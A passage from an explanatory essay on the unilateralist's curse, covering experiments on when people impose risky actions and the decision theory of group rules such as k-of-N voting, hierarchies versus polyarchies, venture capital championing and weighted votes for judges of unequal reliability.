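We can't learn from historical cases how often people act when they should hold back, because hardly anyone records the refusals. In an experiment, the researcher decides how many people can act and what each of them knows, and sees every decision, including decisions to do nothing. Researchers can also test whether people are as naive as they are in the basic model, which affects how serious the curse is in practice.

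The main evidence comes from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplemental studies with 847 more. (The lead author, Joshua Lewis of New York University, is not the Lewis who wrote about horsepox.) The studies concerned situations in which any member of a group could "impose" a risky event on everyone. The members shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would further it. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges answered questions about scenarios, while laypeople played economic games.

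People often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But they sometimes declined to impose an event that seemed desirable, because they did not want sole responsibility if it turned out badly. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often.

The paper may not have been peer reviewed. Joshua Lewis's CV (2025) still listed it as a working paper in March 2025, separately from papers that journals had published or invited for revision. Its eight experiments averaged only about 190 people each, so the professional samples were probably small.

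### A game with two boxes

The fifth experiment was an economic game with a best strategy that we can calculate. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, a simulation written for a Santa Fe Institute course in 2025, reproduces its rules:

1. One of two boxes, A or B, contains a prize. Each is equally likely to be the right one.
2. Each player privately receives a signal pointing to one box, with a strength between 51% and 100%. The strength is the probability that the signal is right. An 80% signal, for example, points to the wrong box one time in five.
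3. Each player commits to a threshold and imposes box B if their signal points to B and is at least that strong.
4. The group opens box B if anyone imposes it, and box A otherwise.

All signal strengths are equally likely, and the players' signals are independent. A player who ignored everyone else would impose B whenever their signal pointed to it, since even a 51% signal makes B the better choice. A player who reasoned as in the previous section would also count the others' restraint as evidence for A.

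To find the best threshold, t, we can treat the strengths as evenly spread between 50% and 100%. If B is the right box, each player imposes it with probability 1 − t². If A is right, a player imposes B only when a strong signal is misleading, which has probability (1 − t)². At the best threshold, a player whose signal for B has strength t, and who learns that nobody else is imposing, should find the two boxes equally likely:

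t · (t²)^(N−1) = (1 − t) · (1 − (1 − t)²)^(N−1)

This simplifies to

t/(1 − t) = ((2 − t)/t)^(N−1)

The solution is 50% for one player and exactly two thirds for two. The table gives the solution for larger groups and shows how often the group opens the wrong box under three strategies.

| Players | Best threshold | Wrong box, best threshold | Wrong box, everyone uses 76% | Wrong box, everyone follows their signal |
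|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 74% | 18% | 18% | 30% |
| 5 | 82% | 14% | 16% | 38% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% | 23% | 47% |
| 40 | 96% | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The 76% column reflects roughly what people did. Baldava approximated the players' thresholds from the paper's data. When the prize was one cent, the average was about 76% in a group of three and 77% in a group of forty. Because these are a third party's approximations, the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

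The players were much more cautious than naive actors, who would have used a threshold of about 50%. In groups of three, the players' average threshold was close to the best one. It hardly changed in groups of forty, although the best threshold is more than twenty points higher for groups of that size. A player with a threshold of 77% imposes B in 23% of rounds, compared with 4% at the best threshold for forty players.

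If all forty players use a threshold of 77%, they impose B in 89% of the rounds in which A is right. At the best threshold, they would do so in 6% of those rounds and would fail to impose B in 4% of the rounds in which B is right. Differences between players make wrong impositions more frequent, because the least cautious players impose B most often. In Baldava's approximation, individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 points around the average, and with that variation forty players impose B in about 95% of the rounds in which A is right.

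These results suggest that people make some allowance for the chance that they are wrong, but very little for how many others could act. Telling people that they might be wrong may therefore do little to prevent the curse in large groups, because the players already behaved as if they knew this.

### Fear of sole responsibility

Lewis and colleagues found that avoiding responsibility reduced excessive imposing when only a few people could impose the event and those people knew that the stakes were high.

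The box game suggests why the number of people matters. Suppose A is right and one of three players mistakenly imposes B. If the other two use a threshold of 76%, there is an 89% chance that neither has also imposed B, so the player who did will probably be the only one to blame. In a group of forty, the chance that none of the other 39 has imposed B is only 10%. A wish to avoid sole blame should therefore have less effect in large groups, which most need caution. This explanation is inferred from the game's rules, but it fits the finding.

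Small groups also need less correction. In Baldava's approximation, increasing the prize from one cent to a dollar raises the average threshold by 4.4 points, to about 80% for three players and 81% for forty. The best threshold stays the same because the prize is worth the same in either box. Three players who all use an 80% threshold are now too cautious. When B is right, they miss it 26% of the time, compared with 17% at the best threshold, although they also wrongly impose it less often. Forty players who all use 81% still wrongly impose B 77% of the time.

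Fear of blame is therefore an unreliable substitute for reasoning about what others know. It can produce roughly the right amount of caution in a small group, but only by coincidence, because it depends on who will be held responsible rather than on the evidence that determines the best threshold. If the other players all had worthless signals, for example, a player could learn nothing from their restraint but would be just as exposed to blame.

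Fear of blame can also encourage people to act. *Pivotal Voting* (2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined votes on whether to punish someone. People whose votes could tip their group into punishing were more likely to vote for punishment than people whose votes would not decide the outcome. In short written scenarios, participants held a voter who blocked the group's decision more responsible for the outcome than one who went along with it, so a voter who wanted to avoid blame had a reason to let the punishment go ahead. The same motive might make people quicker to launch a risky remedy if they expect criticism for failing to prevent a disaster.

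### Do people reason about being decisive?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found the same weak response to group size in an earlier experiment on jury decision rules, published in 2000. Coloured jars took the place of defendants. Each participant privately drew a ball that indicated the correct verdict 70% of the time, and then voted. When conviction required unanimity, a single vote to acquit settled the outcome. A participant whose ball suggested innocence was therefore like an actor with a good signal, and could "launch" an acquittal or hold back by voting to convict.

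Under the equilibrium formula from the previous section, participants with such a signal should have launched 69% of the time in groups of three and 35% in groups of six. They actually launched about 64% and 52% of the time. They were slightly too cautious in the small group and too eager in the larger one, as in the box game. They voted against their own signals much less often under majority rule, so at least some of their restraint was a response to the voting rule and not just confusion.

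This partial adjustment considerably reduces the risk of a wrong verdict. If everyone whose ball suggested guilt voted to convict, a group of six with a launch rate of 52% would reach the wrong verdict 35% of the time, compared with 34% in equilibrium and 44% if everyone followed their own signal. People in a group of six can therefore fall well short of the ideal strategy and still get most of its benefit, though the box game suggests that this would not hold for a group of forty.

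Neither experiment shows why people adjust too little. They may not realise that the others' restraint is informative, or they may realise this but fail to consider a situation that has not happened yet. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) separated these explanations by having participants vote alongside computers that followed a known rule. A participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, and that disagreement was evidence about which option was correct. In one version, participants voted without seeing the computers' votes, so they had to imagine the disagreement, while in another they saw the votes first.

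Between 50% and 80% of participants voted badly when they had to imagine the disagreement, depending on how much feedback they received. People did much better when they could see the votes, which means most could draw the right conclusion from other people's choices once they saw them. Experience and hints did not remove the mistake. A later title for the study by Lewis and colleagues, given on co-author Caviola's publication list, attributes unilateral decisions to "failures of reasoning", which is consistent with this result.

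This weakens some of the practical advice in the previous section. A proposer who imagines that several capable people have examined an initiative and decided against it has to reason in a way that people find difficult. Where asking is safe, finding out what others have actually decided would probably work better. If a laboratory learns that three others made the same discovery and chose not to publish, it doesn't need to imagine their restraint. It would still have to ask why they held back, because other laboratories, unlike Esponda and Vespa's computers, don't follow a known rule.

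### Independent signals, known numbers and small stakes

The players' signals in the box game are independent by design. A threshold of 77% is best for a group of between three and four independent players, so it is much too low for forty. But if all forty received the same signal, the best threshold would be 50%, and 77% would be too cautious. Outside the laboratory, people who could act alone often share sources, so a habit of ignoring group size may serve them better there than in the game. The experiment can't show whether the habit developed for that reason.

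The game also makes all the players equally reliable over many rounds. One player may have a stronger signal in a particular round, but nobody is consistently better informed. The game therefore can't show whether poor judges defer to better ones, or whether the people who most want to act tend to judge badly. Separate experiments have studied pairs of judges who differ in reliability.

Players know exactly how reliable each of their signals is. A signal labelled 96% is right 96% of the time, whereas a scientist who feels 96% sure may be right much less often. Someone could learn the best threshold in the game and still act too often in real life because they overrate their own evidence. The experiment does show that the curse can occur without overconfidence, since people succumbed to it with accurate information about their own reliability.

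The players also know how many others can act, which nobody knew in the horsepox case. Withholding this number might not change people's behaviour much, because they barely used it when they had it. But it would make the best threshold harder to find, and a player who correctly allowed for group size in the experiment might fail to do so if they had to estimate it.

The game gives players less incentive to choose well than its one-dollar prize suggests. Suppose a player knows that 39 others all use a threshold of 77%. The player should then impose B only if their signal is certain, because if B were right, someone else would almost surely impose it. But switching from 77% to this stricter threshold raises the group's chance of opening the right box by only 0.3 percentage points, since the others usually settle the outcome anyway. That is worth about a third of a cent per round. Players who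 could have reasoned better may not have made the effort because they had so little to gain.

The scenario studies have the opposite weakness. Elected policymakers and doctors know more about consequential decisions than most laypeople do, but a bad answer to a hypothetical question harms nobody. Real stakes might make them more cautious, as the findings on responsibility suggest, particularly if only a few people could act and a failure could end a career. Real stakes might also make them more eager to act if success would bring fame or money, but then a private goal would partly replace the shared one. Both kinds of study found errors in the same direction, so it is less likely that either format alone produced them, but neither tested professionals making decisions that would have real consequences for them.

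## Choosing a group rule when members judge equally well

In the experiments, people didn't adjust enough for what others knew, especially in large groups. Group members who can communicate don't have to rely on each person getting that adjustment right, because they can agree on a rule for deciding together. For now, we assume that all the members judge equally well and that their errors are independent.

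### Five actors, several rules

Bostrom and colleagues compare several rules for a group of five. The one-is-enough rule applies by default if the members don't agree on another. The "tallest decides" rule represents any arbitrary way of picking one person to decide alone. To follow it, members need to know who else could act, but not what the others think.

A majority vote demands more of members, because they have to find one another, vote and accept the result, although each communicates only a yes or a no. Pooling demands the most, because members have to share all their evidence and act on their best joint estimate.

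The table also includes the private threshold of 1.13, which was the best rule for five actors who cannot talk to each other. Errors have a spread of 1, and the average gain is calculated assuming, as before, that true values have mean 0 and spread 1.

| Rule | What members must communicate | Launch if V* = −1 | Missed if V* = +1 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is enough | Nothing | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
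| Tallest decides | Who could act, and who is tallest | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Private threshold | Nothing, if all know the threshold | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | A yes or no each | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| Pooled evidence | Everything they know | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.36 |

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the majority vote comes close to the result of someone who knew every true value (a gain of 0.40), and the averages support this. Voting recovers 92% of what the group would gain by moving from one-is-enough to full pooling, even though each member reveals only whether their estimate is above or below zero. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the tallest-decides rule as coming close to the rules that use communication. That seems generous, since the tallest-decides rule recovers less than half of that gain. It also gives no protection if the tallest member is biased.

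Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors who can't hold a real vote imagine one. Each actor launches the initiative only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would approve it. If everyone predicts the others perfectly, the result is the same as in a real vote. But an actor in this model who knows nothing about the others' views has only their own estimate. If that estimate is favourable, they should expect most of the others to have favourable estimates too. So they will launch in the same cases as a naive actor, and the average gain falls back to 0.21.

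The imagined vote therefore helps only if optimists know that they are unusually optimistic, a condition Bostrom and colleagues also state. Suppose each actor who favours an initiative worth −1 has an independent 80% chance of noticing when the majority is opposed. The probability of a launch is then 16%, about the same as if one person decided for everyone.

A real vote works only if the losers comply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine four nations that agree to abide by a vote on a climate engineering project, and a fifth that wants to vote but will follow its own judgement whatever the result. For an initiative worth −1, this defector raises the probability of a launch from 3% to 17%. Excluding the fifth nation from the vote doesn't change that probability if the other four still require three yeses. Excluding it could still be justified because it has not made the sacrifice the others are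 making, and because exclusion might encourage nations to comply.

It is also unclear who should vote. If three actors could launch an initiative and two of them favour it, a vote among the three will approve it, even if it would affect millions of people and nearly all of them think it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues leave this question open, but note that the people able to act are fairly easy to identify in many cases. A wider vote might add useful judgements, but it could also change the purpose of voting from finding out whether the initiative is good to giving those affected a say.

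### Why talking may not produce agreement

Since pooling did best, members might expect to settle the matter by talking. A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 seems to support this. He proved that if rational people start with the same prior beliefs, update them correctly on their evidence, and have common knowledge of their current conclusions, then those conclusions must be identical. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the conclusions, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

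For example, suppose two actors estimate an initiative's value at +2 and −1. Both know that true values have mean 0 and spread 1 and that each estimate has an independent error of spread 1. After the Bayesian correction, the first actor expects the initiative to be worth +1 and the second expects −0.5. When they announce these figures, each can double the other's figure to recover the original estimate. Both then combine the two estimates in the same way and expect the initiative to be worth +0.33. They agree because each has treated the other's conclusion as evidence, not out of politeness.

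Agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee that the actors have used everything they know. Suppose two laboratories each run a test that is equally likely to come out positive or negative, and the initiative is good only if the two results match. Each laboratory puts the chance that the initiative is good at 50%, whatever its own result. They learn nothing by sharing these estimates, but would learn whether the initiative is good if they shared their test results. A group should therefore exchange evidence where it can, even if its members already agree.

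Real people often fail to satisfy Aumann's conditions, and Bostrom and colleagues consider the assumption of identical priors especially doubtful. When priors differ, sharing evidence narrows disagreement but does not remove it in close cases. Suppose one member believes that initiatives of this kind are worth +1 on average and another believes −1, both with a spread of 1. If they see the same single estimate, they will disagree about whether to launch whenever it lies between −1 and +1. If they see the same five estimates, they will disagree only when the average lies between −0.2 and +0.2.

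Communication also has practical limits. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it takes time and money, that actors may not be able to identify one another, and that disclosing the evidence may itself be the initiative they disagree about. They add that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and joint discussion.

If members want different things, they may also have reason to mislead one another. In *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, Li and Xu study a project that needs the consent of two people, one of whom runs a test and can misreport the result. If several results would lead her to propose the project, she will always report the most persuasive one, so the other person can't rely on the details. Li and Xu show that she can do no better than a test with two results, one for proposing the project and one for dropping it. She may even benefit from learning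 less than she could for free, because that makes her proposal more credible. These problems don't arise in the basic model, where everyone has the same goal and so has no reason to lie.

Discussion sometimes produces a consensus. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they reached broad agreement on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a case where researchers created a procedure for deciding jointly. A group that can't reach such a consensus needs to decide how many members must approve an action before it goes ahead.

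### How many yeses to require

Under a k-of-N rule, the initiative goes ahead if at least k of the N members approve. One-is-enough is k = 1, and unanimity is k = N. The table shows every such rule for five independent members whose errors have a spread of 1. Each member has an 84% chance of correctly judging an initiative worth +1 or −1.

The last three columns show the average loss from mistakes per proposal if good and harmful initiatives are equally common. The less serious of the two mistakes counts as a loss of 1.

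| Yeses required (k) | Harmful initiative approved | Good initiative approved | Both mistakes cost 1 | Harmful launch costs 10 | Missed benefit costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 99.99% | 0.29 | 2.89 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% | 0.09 | 0.91 | **0.10** |
| 3 | 3% | 97% | **0.03** | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% | 0.09 | **0.10** | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 2.89 |

A simple majority is best if a harmful launch and a missed benefit are equally bad. If a harmful launch is ten times as bad as a missed benefit, the group should require four yes votes. If a missed benefit is ten times as bad, it should require two. Even with a tenfold difference, the best rule is only one vote away from a majority. Unanimity would prevent nearly all the harm, but it would also block more than half of the good initiatives.

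To find the best k for other costs, suppose that j of the N members say yes. Each no cancels one yes, which leaves a surplus of 2j − N yeses. If every member is right with probability p and the prior odds are even, the odds that the initiative is good are (p/(1 − p))^(2j−N). Let R be the cost of a harmful launch divided by the cost of a missed benefit. The group should launch if those odds exceed R, which means that

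j > N/2 + ln R / (2 ln(p/(1 − p)))

The best k is the smallest whole number of yeses that satisfies this condition. If good and harmful initiatives are not equally common, R should first be multiplied by the ratio of harmful to good ones. An R of 10 therefore has the same effect as ten harmful initiatives for every good one.

For the five members in the table, three yeses give odds of 5.3 to 1 that the initiative is good, four give 149 to 1, and five give about 4,200 to 1. They should use a simple majority if R is between 0.19 and 5.3, require four yeses if it is between 5.3 and 149, and require unanimity if it is between 149 and about 4,200. Above that, they should not launch even if everyone approves. One-is-enough is best only if missing a benefit is at least 149 times as bad as a harmful launch. A group therefore doesn't need a precise figure for R, since quite different estimates often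 lead to the same rule.

The members' ability matters as much as R. If R is 10 and each member is right only 60% of the time, even five yeses give odds of just 7.6 to 1, so a group of five should never launch. If the members are right 84% of the time, the best rule stays at one vote more than a simple majority as the group grows, which means 4 of 5, 12 of 21 or 52 of 101. Requiring four-fifths of a larger group would make it far too cautious. These figures would change if the votes were correlated, because extra yeses would then add less evidence.

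### Polyarchies and hierarchies

Economists analysed these rules decades before the curse had a name. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1986, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of organising an economy. In a "polyarchy", two firms screen projects separately, and a project rejected by one can still go ahead at the other. In a "hierarchy", a lower office sends the projects it likes to a higher office, and only those the higher office also approves go ahead. When the two screeners are equally good, polyarchy is the one-is-enough rule and hierarchy is unanimity.

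The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than the hierarchy. Both systems make the same decision when the two screeners agree, so they differ only on projects with mixed reviews, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. The polyarchy therefore does better if those projects are profitable on average.

Which rule is better depends on the screeners' habits, as the cautious and eager actors from an earlier example show. A cautious screener approves 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. With two such screeners, 48% of good projects and 18% of bad ones get mixed reviews. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy does better. An eager screener approves 90% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, which reverses the two percentages, so the hierarchy does better. Cautious screeners also do better in a hierarchy if fewer than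 27% of the projects are good.

These comparisons assume that screeners keep the same standards in both systems. Sah and Stiglitz also let screeners choose how promising a project must look before they accept it. Firms in a polyarchy then set a higher standard than offices in a hierarchy, because nobody checks a project after they accept it and some of the projects they see have already been rejected elsewhere.

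This adjustment can change which system is better. In an example with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good. Both systems raise their standards when most projects are bad, but the polyarchy also gives good projects a second chance. This result may depend on the errors in the example having an upper limit, which means a high enough standard can keep out every bad project. Still, the example suggests that the one-is-enough rule does badly in the basic model partly because naive actors don't raise their standards.

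In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to committees with any k. They proved that majority rule is best if members are equally prone to both mistakes and a project picked at random would break even. If the set of projects is worse, the best k is higher. When the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members improve, as in the examples above.

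They also considered the work of reviewing projects. In a committee of five, every member examines every project. A hierarchy of five stops at the first no, so an initiative worth −1 gets only 1.2 reviews on average. An initiative worth +1 gets 3.6, and each review may add a delay. A polyarchy that passes rejected projects along does the opposite, approving good projects quickly and reviewing bad ones repeatedly. A group that mostly receives bad proposals could save a lot of work by reviewing them in sequence and stopping at the first no.

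Sah and Stiglitz argue that members have no reason to vote against their own judgement if each approves at least half of good projects and at most half of bad ones. But they compare only following one's judgement with voting against it. Strategic voters may prefer to ignore their judgement, as the fifteen actors sometimes did under the one-is-enough rule. Choosing the right k solves this problem for equally reliable members. If a member's vote is decisive, k − 1 others have said yes. The evidence then justifies launching if that member also judges the project good, but not otherwise, so voting honestly is best.

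### What happens in real committees

Unlike the actors in the historical cases, investment funds leave a record of what they rejected. Their reports show which stocks they bought, and anyone can look up the performance of the stocks they passed over. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) used such records to test Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on more than 150,000 decisions by 609 mutual funds.

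Csaszar classified the funds using descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research firm. Some had one manager, some had several who each bought stocks independently, and some had several who decided together. In his study, a fund made an error of commission if it bought a stock that then did worse than the average of those it could have bought, and an error of omission if it passed over one that did at least as well as that average. He also adjusted his measures for how many stocks each fund bought and how many it could choose from.

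Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer errors of commission and made more errors of omission, as the theory predicts. But the difference in structure did not affect their financial returns. The losses from more errors of omission seem to have roughly offset the savings from fewer errors of commission. This supports the predicted trade-off but gives no reason to think either structure is generally better.

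We can't learn from the study how well a majority vote works, because fewer than 1% of the funds used a rule between one-is-enough and unanimity. When a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar had to assume that they decided by consensus. The funds also chose their own structures, so some of the differences might come from the kind of manager who prefers to work alone.

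A change of rule can also change how people vote. Piezunka and Schilke's *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* opens with the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, whose investment committee kept turning down start-ups that later succeeded. The firm changed its rule so that a single yes vote was enough to invest. Committee members then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted.

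Piezunka and Schilke tested this in ten experiments. In the first, 140 business students in teams of three to five read about nine young companies and voted on whether to invest. The team gained two points for each success and lost one for each failure. Students whose team needed only one yes vote approved 2.86 companies on average, while those whose team needed two approved 3.89. Later experiments varied the group size and let members discuss the companies before voting, and the effect persisted.

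This caution offsets roughly two fifths of the increase in investment that the rule change would otherwise cause. Suppose the members of a team of five vote independently and are equally likely to approve each company. At the students' average rates, the team would invest in 72% of companies under the two-vote rule and 85% under the one-vote rule. If the students had not become more cautious, the second figure would have been 94%. A real group that changes its rule should check how its members vote afterwards, since the percentages in the k-of-N table hold only if each member's standards stay the same.

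### When one enthusiast should be enough

Some successful investors choose the one-is-enough rule deliberately. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues document in *Catching outliers* that investment committees at major venture capital firms let one partner "champion" an early-stage investment, even if the others are less keen. The firms say they do this to catch outliers. An earlier version of the paper, *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), reports that a substantial share of prominent American venture investors used such a rule for early investments. The same firms switch to majority or unanimous voting for later-stage ones.

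A venture investor can lose no more than the money invested, but a rare success may return many times that amount. But a large possible gain is not enough to justify the rule. In the five-member example, a lone yes leaves odds of 149 to 1 against the initiative, so with even prior odds the gain would have to be more than 149 times the loss. In Malenko and colleagues' model, the partners also judge different aspects of a company. An exceptional company may be outstanding in one respect and flawed in others, so a no from a partner who judged another aspect is only weak evidence against it.

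Suppose five partners each examine a different aspect of a company, and one company in fifty is outstanding in exactly one of these aspects. The partner who examines that aspect recognises its quality 90% of the time. Each partner mistakes an ordinary aspect for an outstanding one 5% of the time. An outstanding company earns 50 times the stake, and any other company loses the whole stake.

If one yes is enough, the firm invests in 92% of the outstanding companies and 23% of the others, and gains an average of 0.70 of a stake per proposal. Under a majority rule, it avoids nearly all the bad investments but invests in only 1.3% of the outstanding companies, and gains 0.01 of a stake. If an outstanding company earned only 5 times the stake, the firm would lose 0.13 of a stake per proposal when one yes was enough, and would roughly break even under a majority rule. Malenko and colleagues also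 conclude, more generally, that one champion should be enough if exceptional values are common enough and large enough, as with early-stage companies, and that otherwise the group should require more agreement.

The argument reverses for initiatives with modest benefits and a small chance of disaster. Suppose 49 out of 50 initiatives are worth +1, but the other has one hidden flaw that makes it worth −50. Five reviewers each examine a different aspect of an initiative. The reviewer who examines the flawed aspect notices the problem 90% of the time, and a reviewer who examines a sound aspect raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

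A majority vote would now approve almost 99% of the disastrous initiatives, because four of the five reviewers have probably seen nothing wrong. The group would lose an average of 0.01 per proposal, compared with 0.02 under the one-is-enough rule. A lone objection deserves as much weight here as a lone champion's enthusiasm does in venture capital. If any reviewer can veto an initiative, the group approves only 8% of the disasters and still approves 77% of the sound initiatives, for an average gain of 0.68 per proposal.

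A proposer who cites venture capital to defend acting alone would therefore have to show that the possible losses are limited too. A fund's partners can cap their losses by limiting how much they invest, but a laboratory that publishes a dangerous method cannot cap the harm, most of which would fall on other people.

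## Weighting votes and delegating when reliability differs

An equal vote for every member wastes information when some members judge better than others. On the panel of one expert and four ordinary members, the expert is right 90% of the time, the others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of all five is right 79% of the time, and letting the expert decide alone would raise that to 90%. We need to know how much weight each vote should get to work out when one person should decide and when the others should be able to overrule them.

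### How much each vote should count

As before, a yes from a member who is right with probability p multiplies the odds that the initiative is good by p/(1 − p), and a no divides them by the same amount. If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and each member has a weight of

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The group adds up the weights of the members who say yes, subtracts the weights of those who say no, and launches the initiative if the result is greater than ln R. As in the previous section, R is the loss from launching a harmful initiative divided by the loss from missing a good one, multiplied by the ratio of harmful to good initiatives. A member who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight because their yes is evidence that the initiative is harmful.

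Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied this problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* for groups such as the three department heads who manage a firm. Shapley and Grofman (1984) give the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* and mention that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics. They add that unequal prior odds change the majority a group should require but not each member's weight.

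On our panel, the expert's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each ordinary member's is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The four ordinary members have a combined weight of 1.62, so they can't outweigh the expert even if they all agree. With R = 1, the best weighted vote is therefore the same as letting the expert decide. Overruling the expert would take six ordinary members, with a combined weight of 2.43, all voting the other way. That would seldom happen, so having six ordinary members instead of four would raise the panel's accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%.

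Less reliable members are more useful when there are two experts. Shapley and Grofman consider a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one expert alone, but the best weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under that vote, the group follows the two experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. Many different sets of weights produce this same rule, so the group doesn't need to know anyone's reliability precisely.

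The panel should let the expert decide alone only if the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. The table gives the best rule for other values of R.

| Cost ratio R | Best rule for the panel |
|---|---|
| 0.56 to 1.8 | The expert decides alone |
| 1.8 to 4 | The expert and at least one other must approve |
| 4 to 9 | The expert and at least two others must approve |
| 9 to 20 | The expert and at least three others must approve |
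| 20 to 46 | All five must approve |
| Above 46 | Never launch |

Suppose good and harmful initiatives are equally common, and that missing a good one is a loss of 1 while launching a harmful one is a loss of 10. If an expert decides alone and follows their own verdict, the group's average loss is 0.55 per proposal, which is worse than the 0.50 it would lose by never launching anything. Requiring at least three other members to approve as well reduces the loss to 0.38. So the ordinary members, who have no useful role when the stakes are equal, are a valuable check when a harmful launch is much worse than a missed benefit.

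A single probability p is too crude for members who lean towards yes or no. The eager actor from an earlier example approves 90% of good initiatives and 40% of harmful ones. Their yes has a weight of ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, while their no has a weight of ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79. For the cautious actor, who approves 60% of good initiatives and 10% of harmful ones, the two weights are reversed. A group should therefore give less weight to the approval of someone who likes most plans than to their objections.

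### Weighting numerical estimates

When members give numerical estimates with independent errors, the group should average them with weights proportional to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of member i's error. If the weights aᵢ add up to 1, the variance of the average is the sum of aᵢ²σᵢ². Giving a member slightly more weight raises this sum at a rate of 2aᵢσᵢ². If two members had different rates, the group could reduce the variance by shifting weight from the one with the higher rate to the other. The variance is therefore lowest when all the rates are equal, which means aᵢ must be proportional to 1/σᵢ².

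In the earlier example, four careful actors have a spread of 0.5 and a careless one has a spread of 2. The careless actor's spread is four times as large, so their estimate should have one sixteenth of the weight of a careful actor's, or 1.5% of the total. For an initiative worth −1, the weighted average is wrongly positive about three times in 100,000, compared with 1.3% of the time for an equal average. Leaving the careless actor out would be almost as good as weighting them correctly.

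Correlation between errors usually reduces the weight of the less reliable judge further. For two judges with error correlation ρ, the best weights are in the ratio

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) : (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂)

If the spreads are 1 and 2, the second judge should have 20% of the weight when ρ = 0 and none when ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 0.75, the formula gives the second judge a weight of −25% and the first 125%. The group subtracts part of the second judge's estimate because it is mainly useful as a sign of the error that both judges share. Few groups could know ρ well enough to risk a negative weight, so a weight of zero would usually be safer.

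For correlated votes, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing members into blocs whose errors are correlated within each bloc but not between them. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how often that rule is right, and treats the bloc as a single voter. For example, if the four ordinary members all repeat one consultant's report, their combined weight is 0.41, the same as one member's.

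Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give a formula for partial copying. Suppose each member follows an opinion leader with probability α and otherwise judges alone. If n members including the leader all vote the same way, their combined weight is about

ln(p/(1 − p)) + (n − 1) · ln[(α + (1 − α)p)/(α + (1 − α)(1 − p))]

If the ordinary members follow a leader half the time, four identical votes have a combined weight of 0.81, half what it would be if the members were independent. It would take 15 such members, all in agreement, to outweigh the expert.

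No set of weights is best for every kind of dependence. Shapley and Grofman imagine three judges, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 81% of the time. But if all three agree, they must be wrong. A group that follows the majority when the judges split and does the opposite when they all agree would be right 82% of the time. The case is artificial, but it shows why unanimity shouldn't entirely reassure a group that suspects its members are hiding something from one another, or that someone has misled one of them.

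### When a simple majority is good enough

A group that doesn't know who its best judges are may still know roughly its members' average chance of being right. Grofman and colleagues review what follows from that average alone, assuming independent votes and a simple majority. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if the average is above 50%, however unequal the members are, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below 50%.

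In small groups, an average reliability slightly above 50% does not guarantee that the majority beats a coin toss. Three members who are right 100%, 28% and 28% of the time average 52%, but their majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two poor judges often outvote the perfect one. Grofman and colleagues report that an average above 52.9% does guarantee that the majority beats a coin toss, and that the majority cannot do so if the average is below about 47.1%.

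Beating a coin toss is a low standard, and the members' average reliability is a poor guide to whether another rule would do better than majority voting. The members of our panel are right 66% of the time on average. If all five were right 66% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 78% of the time, almost the same as our panel's 79%. The average therefore predicts the majority's accuracy well, but it doesn't show that one member alone would be right 90% of the time.

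Grofman and colleagues also mention unpublished work suggesting that the best weights do not improve much on a simple majority in large groups. If we make the panel five times as large, with five experts and twenty ordinary members, a simple majority is right 96% of the time and the best weighted vote 99%. The advantage of weighting falls from 11 percentage points to less than 4. That difference can still matter when the stakes are high, because the weighted vote makes only about one sixth as many mistakes.

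These results depend heavily on members voting independently. If members who are right 60% of the time each copy an equally reliable leader on one vote in five, a large group's majority will be right only about 60% of the time, because the copied votes make the majority agree with the leader nearly every time.

### Abstaining in favour of better judges

Members can choose to give up their influence without anyone assigning weights. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (*The Swing Voter's Curse*, 1996) showed that poorly informed voters can have good reason to abstain even when they have an opinion and voting is no burden.

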